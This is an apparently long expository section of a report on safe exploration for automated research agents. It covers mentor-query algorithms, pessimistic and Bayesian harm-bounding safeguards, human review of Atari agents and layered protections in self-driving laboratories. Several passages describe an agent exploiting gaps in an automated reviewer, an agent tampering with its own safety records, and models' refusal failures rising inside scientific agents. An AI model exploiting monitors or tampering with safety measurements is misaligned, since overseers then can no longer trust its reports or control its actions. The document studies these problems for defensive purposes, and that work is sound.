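Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for an agent that faces a series of situations and chooses between two actions in each. A laboratory could treat every proposed experiment as a situation, with "run it" and "reject it" as the actions. The agent must know a class of rules that includes the mentor's actual rule. For example, the mentor might approve every feed rate below some threshold that the agent doesn't know. The agent reduces this class to a finite list of candidate rules and gives them equal weights. For each proposed experiment, it then does the following:

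1. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor, however familiar the proposal is. It then lowers the weight of the candidate rules that would have answered differently.
2. If it did not ask, it picks a candidate rule at random, favoring those with more weight, and notes that rule's answer.
3. It looks for the most similar recorded case in which the mentor gave the same answer.
4. If that case is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor, follows the advice and records it.
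5. Otherwise, it follows the candidate rule's answer without asking.

Suppose the candidate rule allows a feed rate of 13.2, and the mentor has approved 12.0 and rejected 13.1. The rejection is the closest advice, but it is no evidence that 13.2 is safe, so the agent measures the distance from 13.2 to the approved rate of 12.0.

The weighting of rules limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's rule, and the distance check limits the harm each time it does. Suppose the agent plans a million experiments, each described by a single number between 0 and 1. The algorithm then sets p at 10% and the distance at 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. If the risk from using another case's advice grows by at most 1 per unit of distance, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so together they add at most about 0.01, or 1%.

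### What counts as similar

This calculation relies on local generalization, the assumption that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The added risk can grow by at most L per unit of distance, and L was 1 in the example. Unlike an agent that certifies settings with a Lipschitz constant, this one never measures a safety margin and doesn't need to know L. But the guarantee still depends on L. If L were 50, the added risk in the example would be about 50%.

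Whether the assumption holds depends on how people describe the experiments. "Add the acid to the water" and "add the water to the acid" are nearly identical as text, but the second can make concentrated acid boil and splash. An agent that compared only the wording would treat the dangerous procedure as familiar. The agent needs a reliable way to measure how far each experiment is from earlier ones, but not a full numerical description of it. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

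Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, even in familiar situations, the agent would have to copy the mentor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues prove that it cannot do this reliably, even when the mentor's rule is simple.

### How complicated the mentor's rule can be

The algorithm works if the class of possible rules has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated, meaning that each comes from a distribution that gives no region a probability more than 1/σ times its share of the space. The bound on added risk grows in proportion to 1/σ. An agent that searches for better results can easily make σ small. If it draws all its proposals from the most promising 1% of the range, σ is at most 0.01 and the bound is at least 100 times larger than if it sampled the range uniformly.

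The situations can follow any pattern if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the situations can force on even the best learner. This is a much stricter condition than a finite VC dimension. A single unknown threshold has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always pick a point between the highest approved value and the lowest rejected one.

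Computing time also limits how complicated the rule can be. In the example above, a class with a VC dimension of 1 may require a list of 410,000 candidate rules. With a VC dimension of 5, the list could have about 10²⁸ rules, and the agent would have to update all of their weights. A chemist's judgment about which reactions are safe is probably more complicated than a rule from either class.

### How often the agent has to ask

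If n numbers describe each situation, the algorithm's regret over T experiments is of the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is of the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. For a million experiments, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give these results:

| Numbers describing each experiment | Share of experiments with a question | Added chance of catastrophe |
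|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 53% | 28% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

The share of experiments the agent asks about and its regret both eventually approach zero, but very slowly when n is large. With ten numbers, the agent would need to run about 4.4 trillion experiments before that share fell to half, which would take 120 million years at 100 experiments a day. The regret bound also includes a factor of ln T, about 14 here, which raises the bound for ten numbers above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

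As with SafeOpt, this happens because each added control multiplies the number of small regions needed to cover the space. Research usually involves many choices at once. By the same formula, an agent that adjusts the shares of 20 kinds of training data would ask for help before 85% of a million experiments.

A laboratory could reduce n, the number of quantities used to describe an experiment, by including only the few that affect safety, such as heat released and gas produced. This works only if people know which ones matter. The laboratory could also give the agent records of past decisions at the start. Plaut and colleagues expect that such records could greatly improve their bounds, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space of experiments with its own questions.

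### When one experiment changes the next

The original guarantee compares the agent with the mentor in the situations the agent actually faces. It therefore leaves out some lasting harm, as do other definitions of regret that don't keep penalizing past mistakes. If an agent permanently fouls the reactor's cooling jacket, it has no further regret as long as it then does what the mentor would do with a fouled reactor.

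In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the method to environments in which actions have lasting effects, with no resets and any number of possible states. They compare the total reward of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same state and each then takes its own actions. The agent in the example above would lose reward for every hour that the fouled reactor ran more slowly.

The proof builds the algorithm in three stages:

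1. It turns a standard learner that sees the right answer every time into one that learns from occasional questions.
2. It adds the distance check, so that the agent asks in unfamiliar states.
3. It shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe as well as the mentor also earns nearly as much reward.

The last stage works because the earlier guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, so entering a worse part of the environment can count as a catastrophe. If the added chance of this is R, and it can reduce reward by at most T units, the expected loss is at most about T · R.

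The final theorem limits both the regret and the number of questions to the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, the agent would ask questions in about 3% of steps when n is 1 and about 53% when n is 10. The average loss of reward per step is of the same order. The agent asks less often than under the original algorithm, but its added chance of catastrophe is higher, at about 3% instead of 1% when n is 1.

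The theorem also requires local generalization for the environment. If the agent acts on advice from a similar state, the probabilities of what happens next must be nearly the same as if it had acted on the right advice. The agent must also see the complete state, measure distances between states perfectly and know the class of rules that the mentor might follow. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

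### Asking when possible explanations disagree

A Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to possible explanations of its environment, may judge an experiment very different from all earlier ones if every plausible explanation leads to the same answer. But the true explanation, or something close to it, has to be among those the agent considers, and calculating the probabilities is usually impractical.

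Kosoy calls one version *delegative reinforcement learning*. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", which means that it never enters a trap and that it takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. For each stretch of time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best plan for it. The agent takes an action on its own only if, under every hypothesis it has not discarded, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

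This agent can do better than its advisor because it learns which of the advisor's safe actions is best. Even an advisor that chooses the best action only one time in a hundred is good enough. Kosoy proves that as the planning horizon grows, regret falls and the number of requests rises, both as the fourth root of the horizon. A horizon 10,000 times longer therefore means only ten times as many requests.

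The bound also grows as N^1.5, which makes it weak for realistic problems. With just ten hypotheses and a horizon of a million steps, the bound is about 1, the maximum possible loss. The horizon would have to be about ten billion steps to bring it down to 0.1, even if we ignore the other factors. The proof covers only environments with a finite number of states and actions.

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. When it acts alone, it chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, which is measured as the expected change in its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy.

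The agent can't keep asking its mentor for help at the same rate forever, because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Suppose it starts with 20 bits, equivalent to about a million equally likely combinations of environment and mentor. If each session with the mentor removes half a bit on average, the agent can have only about 40 such sessions.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of asking falls to zero and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The theorem assumes that the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers and that the agent doesn't look further and further ahead as time passes. It gives no time bound for either result and doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe overall. Although the mentor does the exploring, the agent may still enter a trap when it acts alone if it has generalized badly from what it has seen.

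### Preparing for the worst plausible case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that maximizes its worst-case expected reward instead of its overall expected reward. The agent lists possible environments from most to least probable until the list covers a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then looks for the plan with the highest expected reward in whichever listed environment is worst for that plan.

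An agent that judges plans by their worst-case value has little reason to try anything new, so it also has a mentor it can ask for help. To decide whether to ask, it samples one environment and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs. It asks for help when that policy would earn more in that environment than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random amount. It also asks whenever every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

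The main safety theorem concerns an event that has never happened, such as a reactor running at a feed rate above 14. The argument has four steps:

1. Imagine an environment identical to the real one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero.
2. No result from before the event can show that this environment is wrong.
3. If β is high enough, the environment therefore stays on the agent's list.
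4. In that environment, causing the event is worth nothing, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor.

The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time without the mentor is at most (1 − β)/(c · w), where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true environment and c is how likely it considers the imagined environment relative to the true one. If w is one in 1,000 and c is one in 100, keeping this bound at or below 1% requires a β of at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start.

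Nobody has to tell the agent that the event is bad, or even describe it. This helps with dangers nobody listed, but it also means the theorem applies to discoveries as well as disasters. A feed rate of 14 might give excellent results, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would still leave the first attempt to the mentor. The agent can improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. For example, if the mentor flips a coin between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

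The theorem assumes that the agent's list includes the true environment and the imagined one, and that a computer could recognize the event within set limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no practical way to run the agent except with very simple sets of environments.

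### Rejecting experiments by their estimated risk

A Bayesian agent can also use its explanations to check each experiment individually. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calculates upper bounds on the true probability of harm, so that a separate safeguard can reject any action whose bound is too high.

Suppose an agent proposes a new feed rate, and three theories fit the data so far:

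| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of overheating |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 90% | 1% |
| Cooling weakens slightly | 8% | 20% |
| The reaction runs away | 2% | 90% |

The average prediction is 4.3%, so a safeguard that used the average and allowed risks of up to 10% would approve the experiment. But if the least probable theory is true, the reactor will almost certainly overheat.

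Bengio and colleagues instead find the most cautious theory that is still credible. A theory counts as credible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. With α at 5%, only the first two theories qualify, so the bound is 20% and the safeguard rejects the experiment. Lowering α to 1% makes the third theory credible too and raises the bound to 90%.

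This bound holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the agent's initial probability for the true theory. With δ at 10%, an α of 5% is valid only if that initial probability was above 50%. The bound remains valid when each experiment depends on earlier results, as in research. The paper also gives a simpler bound, which uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm (the runaway reaction in this example). But the simpler bound assumes independent data and becomes valid only after an unknown number of observations.

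Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in 10,000 simulated episodes with ten available actions. To represent a conflict between profit and safety, they made any action that earned too much reward cause an explosion. When α was close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the safeguard did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

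Choosing α is difficult even in this small test. The test started with 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.005%, and the safeguard is very cautious at values that low. The safeguard also limits the risk of each action separately, so the total risk over an episode can still be high.

The method may also help against an agent that interferes with its own safety records. One theory might define harm as the reactor overheating, and another as the thermometer recording overheating. Both make the same predictions while the thermometer works, so the data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, both are likely to remain credible. If tampering also counts as harm under the first theory, the safeguard can reject the agent's first attempt to tamper.

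Bengio and colleagues leave several practical problems open, including how to calculate the probabilities efficiently and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate. To keep the agent from being too cautious, they suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior. In a laboratory, the safeguard could send rejected proposals to a person instead of blocking them.

### When the mentor does not know either

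Research agents are most useful for experiments that nobody has done before, but a mentor's advice is least reliable for those experiments. Most of the guarantees above compare the agent with its mentor, so they offer little protection when the mentor is unreliable. An agent that perfectly copies a chemist who is guessing has zero regret, even if the guesses cause many disasters. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the agent at all unless there is a mentor who is almost always safe.

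A good safety record doesn't prove that a mentor can recognize danger. Cohen and colleagues warn that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complex and unfamiliar. For example, a chemist who has never made a certain family of unstable compounds will have had no accidents making them. If an agent proposes to make one, the chemist's record doesn't show whether he or she will see the problem.

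What the agent asks therefore matters. The guarantees assume that the mentor demonstrates what they would do. A laboratory is more likely to ask a reviewer whether the agent's plan is safe, which requires the reviewer to recognize dangers they might never have encountered. Asking "What would you do here?" draws on the mentor's habits as well as their knowledge, and those habits may be safe for reasons the mentor can't explain.

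Copying a cautious mentor also has a drawback. If the chemist would never make the compound, neither will the agent, and the laboratory will learn nothing new about it. A different experiment may be best, such as a trial with a few milligrams behind a shield, but a reviewer who can only approve or reject can't propose one. Laboratories should therefore let reviewers say they don't know and require a smaller test first.

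A second reviewer helps only by catching dangerous proposals that the first one misses. If both learned from the same textbook, they may miss the same proposals.

### What review costs and what it misses

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human review on agents learning three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked actions that the researchers had defined as catastrophic. An image classifier then learned to imitate these decisions and took over from the person. In the two games with simple catastrophes, the classifier blocked every one and the agent still learned to play well.

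In the third game, *Road Runner*, the final classifier reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never to zero. With an earlier version, the agent found after 16 million frames that it could die in the top right corner of the screen to repeat an easy level for more points. The classifier had not learned to recognize deaths in that position, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without any review. The researchers checked the 20,000 frames used to train the classifier, found errors in the human decisions, and spent 20 minutes correcting them. After retraining, the death rate was 20 times lower.

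Review takes longer when dangers are rarer, because a safer agent produces fewer examples for an automated reviewer to learn from. In *Pong*, the classifier needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. One frame in 166 contained one, and the reviewer spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, so the work took about four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, so that only one frame in 100,000 contained one, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

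These results come from old, simple systems, and the reviewers only had to spot catastrophes that were about to happen. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often an expert or a current language model would miss a danger in a proposed chemical reaction. They do show that an agent can find gaps in an automated reviewer without intending to, because actions that get past the reviewer sometimes earn more reward.

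Reviewing a research proposal also takes longer than 0.8 seconds. If each review takes ten minutes, a laboratory that runs 100 experiments a day would need about 17 hours of review a day to check them all. It would need 12 hours if the agent asked about 72% of them, and less than two if it asked about 10%. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches nine out of ten of these, reviewing every proposal would reduce accidents from about one every ten days to one every 100 days, which may be acceptable if the accidents only break glassware but not if they cause explosions.

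If people hand most of this work to a model, they should keep reviewing a random sample of the proposals it approves, including familiar ones. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm also asks for help at random times, because an agent that asks only when it notices something unfamiliar can't discover that it has misunderstood a familiar case.

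## Applying the methods in automated laboratories

Researchers have tested safe exploration methods on a patient, a drone and two particle accelerators, mostly with good results. In chemistry, the evidence comes mainly from simulations, and some chemical hazards do not fit the methods' assumptions. Automated laboratories therefore also need fixed limits, automatic shutoffs and human supervision.

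### Results on real systems

Sui and colleagues used StageOpt, their two-stage method, to choose electrical stimulation patterns for the spinal cord of a patient with paralysis in all four limbs. They wanted to restore the patient's grip, but a bad pattern could cause pain or set back the rehabilitation. Over 10 weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt chose patterns for a 32-channel electrode, while the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths. None of the patterns was unsafe. The physicians were confident that StageOpt had mapped the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations, and after about 400 it found patterns that worked better than the physicians' own best choice.

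*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small drone. The researchers deliberately included some settings that would crash the drone among the 10,000 available to the agent, and an ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have started with one of them. They set the safety threshold as a minimum performance, assuming that an unstable controller performs badly, and none of SafeOpt's 30 experiments fell below it. That assumption failed in a later test of a different controller, when the drone crashed, and the group added a separate limit on how fast the drone could rotate.

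Particle accelerators are a harder test because they have many limits. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes tuning two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland. The proton accelerator has an *interlock*, an automatic shutoff that stops the beam if certain sensors reach their limits. The agent had to respect 224 such limits at once.

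At low beam power, with five controls, none of the safe methods triggered the interlock. An ordinary Bayesian method triggered it at step 19, and a standard search method at step 12. At full power, with 16 controls, one safe version completed two runs without a shutdown, but another triggered the interlock after 110 steps. For this test, Kirschner and colleagues merged the 224 limits into one, which can give the safety margin sharp corners that a smooth kernel does not fit. They also left out the 10% buffer they recommend below each limit. On the second machine, an X-ray laser, they saw no beam losses.

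These results are encouraging, but they do not test the theorems. The drone experiments used the shortcut multiplier of 2, a hand-set kernel and no Lipschitz constant. The accelerator experiments used a length scale that had worked well in practice, and experts helped choose the range of each control. For the spinal trials, Sui and colleagues give no values for the norm bound B or the Lipschitz constant L. The samples are also small. If we treat the trials as independent, the 564 spinal trials without harm show with 95% confidence only that the risk for that patient was below about 0.5% per trial, and the 30 drone experiments show only that the risk was below about 10% per experiment.

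*Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) compares SafeOpt with constrained optimization for tuning a motor-driven machine axis. SafeOpt broke more limits, even though constrained optimization does not guarantee staying within them during the search. SafeOpt deliberately tests settings near the edge of the safe region, and in this case the best setting was far from the edge. Fixing the kernel's parameters in advance reduced the violations but slowed the search. The engineers therefore used constrained optimization on the real machine, with extra safety measures. If people have good reason to think that the best setting is well inside the safe region, exploring the edge adds risk for little benefit.

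### Tests in chemistry and bioprocessing

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with SafeOpt on a benchmark reactor with two controls, temperature and acidity. Their method stayed within its permitted rate of unsafe experiments at every level of measurement noise. SafeOpt met its target only when the noise was high enough, probably because more noise widens its confidence intervals and makes it more cautious. A laboratory that runs SafeOpt with the bound B set too low could therefore have more accidents after switching to a more accurate thermometer.

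A reactor can also break a limit on the way from one safe setting to another. *ECCBO* (2024) describes a simulated reactor in which the optimizer chose only settings that would be safe once conditions had settled, but the reactor exceeded a limit while moving between two of them. The agent should therefore base its safety margin on the worst moment of the run, including the change of setting, not the final reading.

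*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) cites another group's work in which using safe Bayesian optimization to tune an isotope-separation process reduced violations by about 80%. That reduction is valuable if a violation spoils a batch, but about a fifth of the violations remain, which is too many if a violation can hurt someone.

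### Where smoothness holds and where it fails

These methods suit temperature and flow while the reactor stays in one operating regime, where engineers can calculate L from the heat balance. The methods no longer work near a thermal runaway.

In the simplest model of a runaway, heat output grows exponentially with temperature, while cooling grows only in proportion to the difference between the vessel and its jacket. Suppose the jacket is at 75 °C and heat output doubles with every 10 °C. The setting x is the concentration of the reacting chemical, as a share of the highest concentration at which the temperature can still settle. If the vessel settles θ degrees above the jacket, then

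x = (θ / 14.4) · e^(1 − θ/14.4)

The table gives the resulting temperatures.

| Concentration, share of critical value | Settled temperature | Average rise per percentage point since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.3 °C | – |
| 80% | 81.8 °C | 0.12 °C |
| 90% | 83.8 °C | 0.20 °C |
| 99% | 87.5 °C | 0.41 °C |
| 100% | 89.4 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 101% | Never settles | – |

An agent that had tested concentrations up to 90% would have measured a slope of at most about 0.25 °C per percentage point. Suppose it doubled this to be careful and set L at 0.5. At 90%, the temperature is 6.2 °C below the 90 °C limit, so the agent would certify concentrations up to 102%, where the reaction runs away. No fixed L is high enough all the way to the critical concentration, because the slope there is infinite. People have to keep the agent out of that region another way, such as by lowering the temperature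 limit or fixing the concentration.

A change of reagent causes a different problem, because there may be no useful way to measure the distance between the old experiment and the new one. Two solvents can have almost the same boiling point and density, yet only one of them may react with the catalyst. A kernel that compared only those properties would rate an untested solvent as similar to a tested one even if the untested one was dangerous. Chemists can add more properties to the comparison, but they often do not yet know which ones make a reaction dangerous.

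A hazardous product may not show up in the measurements. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes ways to protect *self-driving laboratories*, in which AI plans the experiments and robots run them. It describes a synthesis that made both the intended product and an unexpected by-product with the same mass, so the instrument could not distinguish them. The system treated the step as successful and continued, but the next steps produced a useless mixture. Nobody was hurt, but the same mistake could have hidden a toxic or unstable product. The remedy was to add a second kind of instrument that measures a different property.

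In biology, the subject can change during the experiment. Sui and colleagues point out that their method assumes the patient's response to stimulation does not improve over time, although the treatment is meant to improve it. Contamination also does not fit a smooth function, because a small lapse in cleaning can leave a few cells that multiply and ruin a whole culture, doing as much damage as a large lapse.

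### Anubis and learning from failed experiments

Many laboratory failures are harmless. A molecule may be impossible to make, or a material may fall apart before anyone can measure it. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for avoiding such failures when nobody knows in advance which experiments will fail. The agent learns only whether each attempt worked, and a failed attempt gives no information about performance.

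Anubis combines the usual model of performance with a second Gaussian process that estimates each setting's chance of success. The agent can use this estimate in three ways:

- It can multiply a setting's score by its chance of success.
- It can consider only settings above a minimum chance, such as 50%.
- It can give more weight to the chance of success as failures become more common.

Hickman and colleagues tested these rules on existing data about 1,276 possible solar-cell materials. Only 111 were stable, and only 7 of those also had the required electrical properties. The table shows average results for finding one of the 7, with the number of experiments calculated from the share of materials each search tried.

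| Rule | Experiments needed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 174 | 90% |
| Ignore the chance of success | 114 | 87% |
| Require at least a 50% chance of success | 52 | 75% |

According to the paper, the 50% rule avoided about 180 failed experiments. This cannot be right, because the search that ignored the chance of success ran only about 114 experiments in total. The averages in the table imply that the rule avoided about 60 failures.

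A stricter rule for choosing experiments can lead to more failures in total if it makes the search longer. In a test with 270 possible drug molecules, 20% of experiments failed when the agent required an 80% chance of success, and 29% failed when it required only a 20% chance. But the stricter search needed about 44 experiments to find the best molecule, compared with 22 for the looser one. By these averages, the stricter search had about nine failures and the looser one had about six.

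Hickman and colleagues assume that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic". Their method depends on this assumption because the agent finds the boundary by crossing it, and the 50% rule allows experiments that are as likely to fail as to succeed. This is a sensible way to learn when a failure wastes a day's work, but if a failure could rupture the vessel, the agent needs a certified set of safe settings. A laboratory can use both methods by first certifying which settings cannot cause serious harm and then letting the agent learn from failures within that set.

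### Fixed limits, shutoffs and layers of protection

A limit that people already know is much easier to enforce than one that the agent has to learn. As Stenger and colleagues note, the agent can check a known limit before it runs the experiment. *Safe-SDL* builds on this idea with several layers of protection, so that an error in one layer does not lead directly to an accident:

1. A language model proposes an experiment but cannot operate the equipment itself.
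2. Separate software, called the safety kernel, checks the proposal against fixed operating limits, such as maximum temperatures and forbidden combinations of chemicals.
3. The safety kernel simulates the whole run, including the change from the current state to the new one.
4. If the simulation is safe, the equipment runs the experiment while sensors compare it with the prediction. A large difference stops the run.
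5. Controllers on the equipment itself refuse or correct unsafe commands, whatever the other software has approved.
6. Passive devices such as relief valves work even if every controller fails.

The correction in step 5 uses a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the safety margin can shrink. If g is the margin, the rule is

rate of change of g ≥ −γ · g

where γ is a constant that engineers choose. Suppose the reactor's limit is 90 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 80 °C the margin is 10 degrees, so the temperature may rise by at most 1 degree per minute. At 89 °C it may rise by at most 0.1 degrees per minute. If the agent asks for more, the controller substitutes the closest command that obeys the rule. Unlike SafeOpt, which chooses between experiments, this rule works during an experiment, so it can prevent the kind of violation that *ECCBO* describes. But it requires a model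 of how the reactor responds, and there must always be some command that slows the heating enough. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it, no such command exists.

*Safe-SDL* includes an example close to the reactor case. A language model planned to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the safety kernel rejected the plan and prompted the model to add the catalyst more slowly. The model then proposed adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the laboratory did safely. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented case but gives no date. The example illustrates how the layers should work together, but we can't tell from one success how often they fail.

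Simulation is also only as reliable as the chemical knowledge it is based on. Engineers can accurately predict the heat from a well-known reaction, but for a new one, *Safe-SDL* recommends assuming a high heat release until experiments show otherwise. Some processes are too fast for a person to correct. One technique for making materials heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, so the equipment has to be safe by design, for example by being unable to store enough energy to do serious damage.

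### Incidents and near misses

There is little public evidence about accidents in self-driving laboratories. *Safe-SDL* lists four kinds of incident: reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions, mix-ups of materials, and errors that weakened the containment of biological experiments. It does not report how often they happen, but it recommends that laboratories record incidents per hour of operation. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for safeguards against accidents "from near-misses to catastrophic failures" and compares these laboratories with self-driving cars.

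Errors can also spread from one step to the next, as in the case of the by-product with the same mass. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that made a small error and kept going. In safe exploration, a wrong result is particularly serious because the agent uses it to certify the next experiment as safe. If the agent confuses two samples, it may certify settings for one chemical using temperatures from another.

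### How well language models recognize laboratory hazards

A language model could review proposed experiments, but only if it recognizes dangerous ones. *Safe-SDL* reports that models often miss hazards on LabSafety Bench, a test built from laboratory scenarios, but does not give their scores. A laboratory would have to test its own agent, for example by giving it plans in which chemists have hidden known hazards. If the agent caught the hazards in all of 100 such plans, the laboratory could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 3% of hazards of that kind.

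There are better figures for whether models refuse harmful requests. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, both alone and inside five scientific agents, which add instructions, tools and extra steps without changing the model. A request counted as a failure if another model judged at least one of three answers harmful.

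GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of plainly worded requests when used alone, 20% in an agent called ChemToolAgent, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. Its failure rate did not change in a fourth agent, STELLA. None of the five agents raised the failure rate of GPT-6-Luna, the newest model tested, on these requests. An agent therefore does not always raise the failure rate, but a laboratory cannot assume that a model will behave as safely inside an agent as it does alone. Lee and colleagues recommend testing the complete agent, and retesting it whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

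Refusing a harmful request is different from recognizing a hazard. A model could refuse every request to make a poison and still approve a well-intentioned plan that overheats a reactor.

### The dispute over autonomy

Supporters of greater autonomy argue that human involvement slows discovery and breaks up the reasoning behind it. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Science*, want a single system to read the instruments, reason about the results and run the next experiment. They would call a laboratory autonomous if it can complete several full research cycles safely with minimal human intervention. In their view, current laboratories are too limited because they search a fixed set of parameters. When an experiment fails, these systems adjust the parameter values instead of reconsidering the hypothesis.

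Supporters can also argue that people cannot check every step in a laboratory that runs as fast as the A-Lab in Berkeley. *Safe-SDL* favors human oversight but warns that operators become less attentive when they have to watch too much data.

The argument for keeping people involved is that they know things nobody has written down. Stricker and colleagues give safety, regulation and the difficulties of larger-scale production as examples. Their system shows an expert each option's predicted performance, uncertainty and chance of meeting the limits, then lets the expert choose. In a simulated cell culture with eight controls, the system did better than ordinary Bayesian optimization when the expert had perfect knowledge, which no real expert has. They also cite a study in which expert knowledge helped most early in the search, while an algorithm alone was more efficient later.

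The A-Lab's history also supports human checks. According to Sisson, a 2023 paper reported that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials without human help. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. This was a scientific problem rather than a safety problem, but a safety certificate depends on the same kind of interpretation.

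*Safe-SDL* proposes a compromise in which a laboratory earns autonomy in stages and loses it after an incident. It suggests that hundreds of successful operations are typically enough to move from continuous human monitoring to independent work within strict limits. That is too few when an incident could cause serious harm. After 300 runs without an incident, the risk could still be as high as 1% per run, or an average of one incident a day in a laboratory that runs 100 experiments a day.

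Both sides accept explicit safety limits, but they disagree mainly about how freely the agent should move beyond the experiments people wrote those limits for. Zhuang and colleagues criticize the fixed set of controls, but it makes certification possible, because an agent cannot calculate a safe distance to an experiment that its model cannot describe. So it makes sense to give an agent a lot of freedom over a feed rate and very little over the choice of chemicals, even in the same laboratory.

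### Dividing the decisions for the reactor

In the small reactor, the peak is 78 °C at a feed rate of 10, the limit is 90 °C and L is 4. The best safe feed rate is about 14, but the agent does not know this.

The hardware has to protect the reactor even if the agent's model is wrong. Engineers first fit a pump that cannot deliver more than 14 milliliters per minute. They then stop it at full speed in controlled tests and find that the liquid already in the vessel can raise the temperature by up to 5 °C more. If the thermometer can be wrong by 1 °C, an independent switch should stop the pump when the reading reaches 84 °C, to keep the reactor from exceeding 90 °C (84 + 1 + 5).

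The agent should work below that level to avoid triggering the switch repeatedly. If its own limit is 82 °C, it has a measured margin of 4 degrees at a feed rate of 10 milliliters per minute. After allowing 1 degree for error, it can certify rates up to 10 + 3/4 = 10.75. It then tests that rate and repeats the calculation. If the temperature continues to rise by about 2 degrees for each additional milliliter per minute, exploration stops near 11.5. The laboratory gives up nearly a fifth of the best safe feed rate in return for protection that does not depend on L.

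| Decision | Who or what controls it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum pump speed, shutoff at 84 °C, shutoff if cooling water stops, pressure relief | Hardware that the agent cannot change | A failure could destroy the vessel |
| Feed rate, within the certified set | Agent, using temperature readings | The temperature varies smoothly, and each run shows how close it came to the limit |
| Which certified rates clog the product filter | Agent, using failed runs | A new filter is cheap |
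| New chemicals, a higher concentration or a larger vessel | Chemist | Earlier runs may not predict the danger |
| Restart after a shutoff, or any change to a limit | Engineer | One of the assumptions may be wrong |

The agent can then run day and night without asking anyone about feed rates. A chemist reviews every change to the chemicals, concentration or vessel, because each one could affect the 90 °C limit, the 5 degrees of extra heating and the value of L. Engineers would have to measure or calculate all three again before the agent could continue.

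## Applying the methods in automated machine learning research

A failed machine learning experiment usually wastes only some computing time. But in 2026, several experiments and tests affected unrelated computer systems. Training can also change a model's behavior in ways that its training data would not suggest, which makes regularity assumptions hard to defend. Automated machine learning research therefore depends less on certifying settings in advance and more on being able to undo a bad result.

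### What an experiment can damage

| Harm | Can the agent measure it? | Does it appear at once? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost computing time or data | Yes, in hours, dollars or missing files | Usually | They can buy more time, but can restore data only from a copy |
| Effects on outside systems | Rarely | Not always, and some cases took months to find | Usually not |
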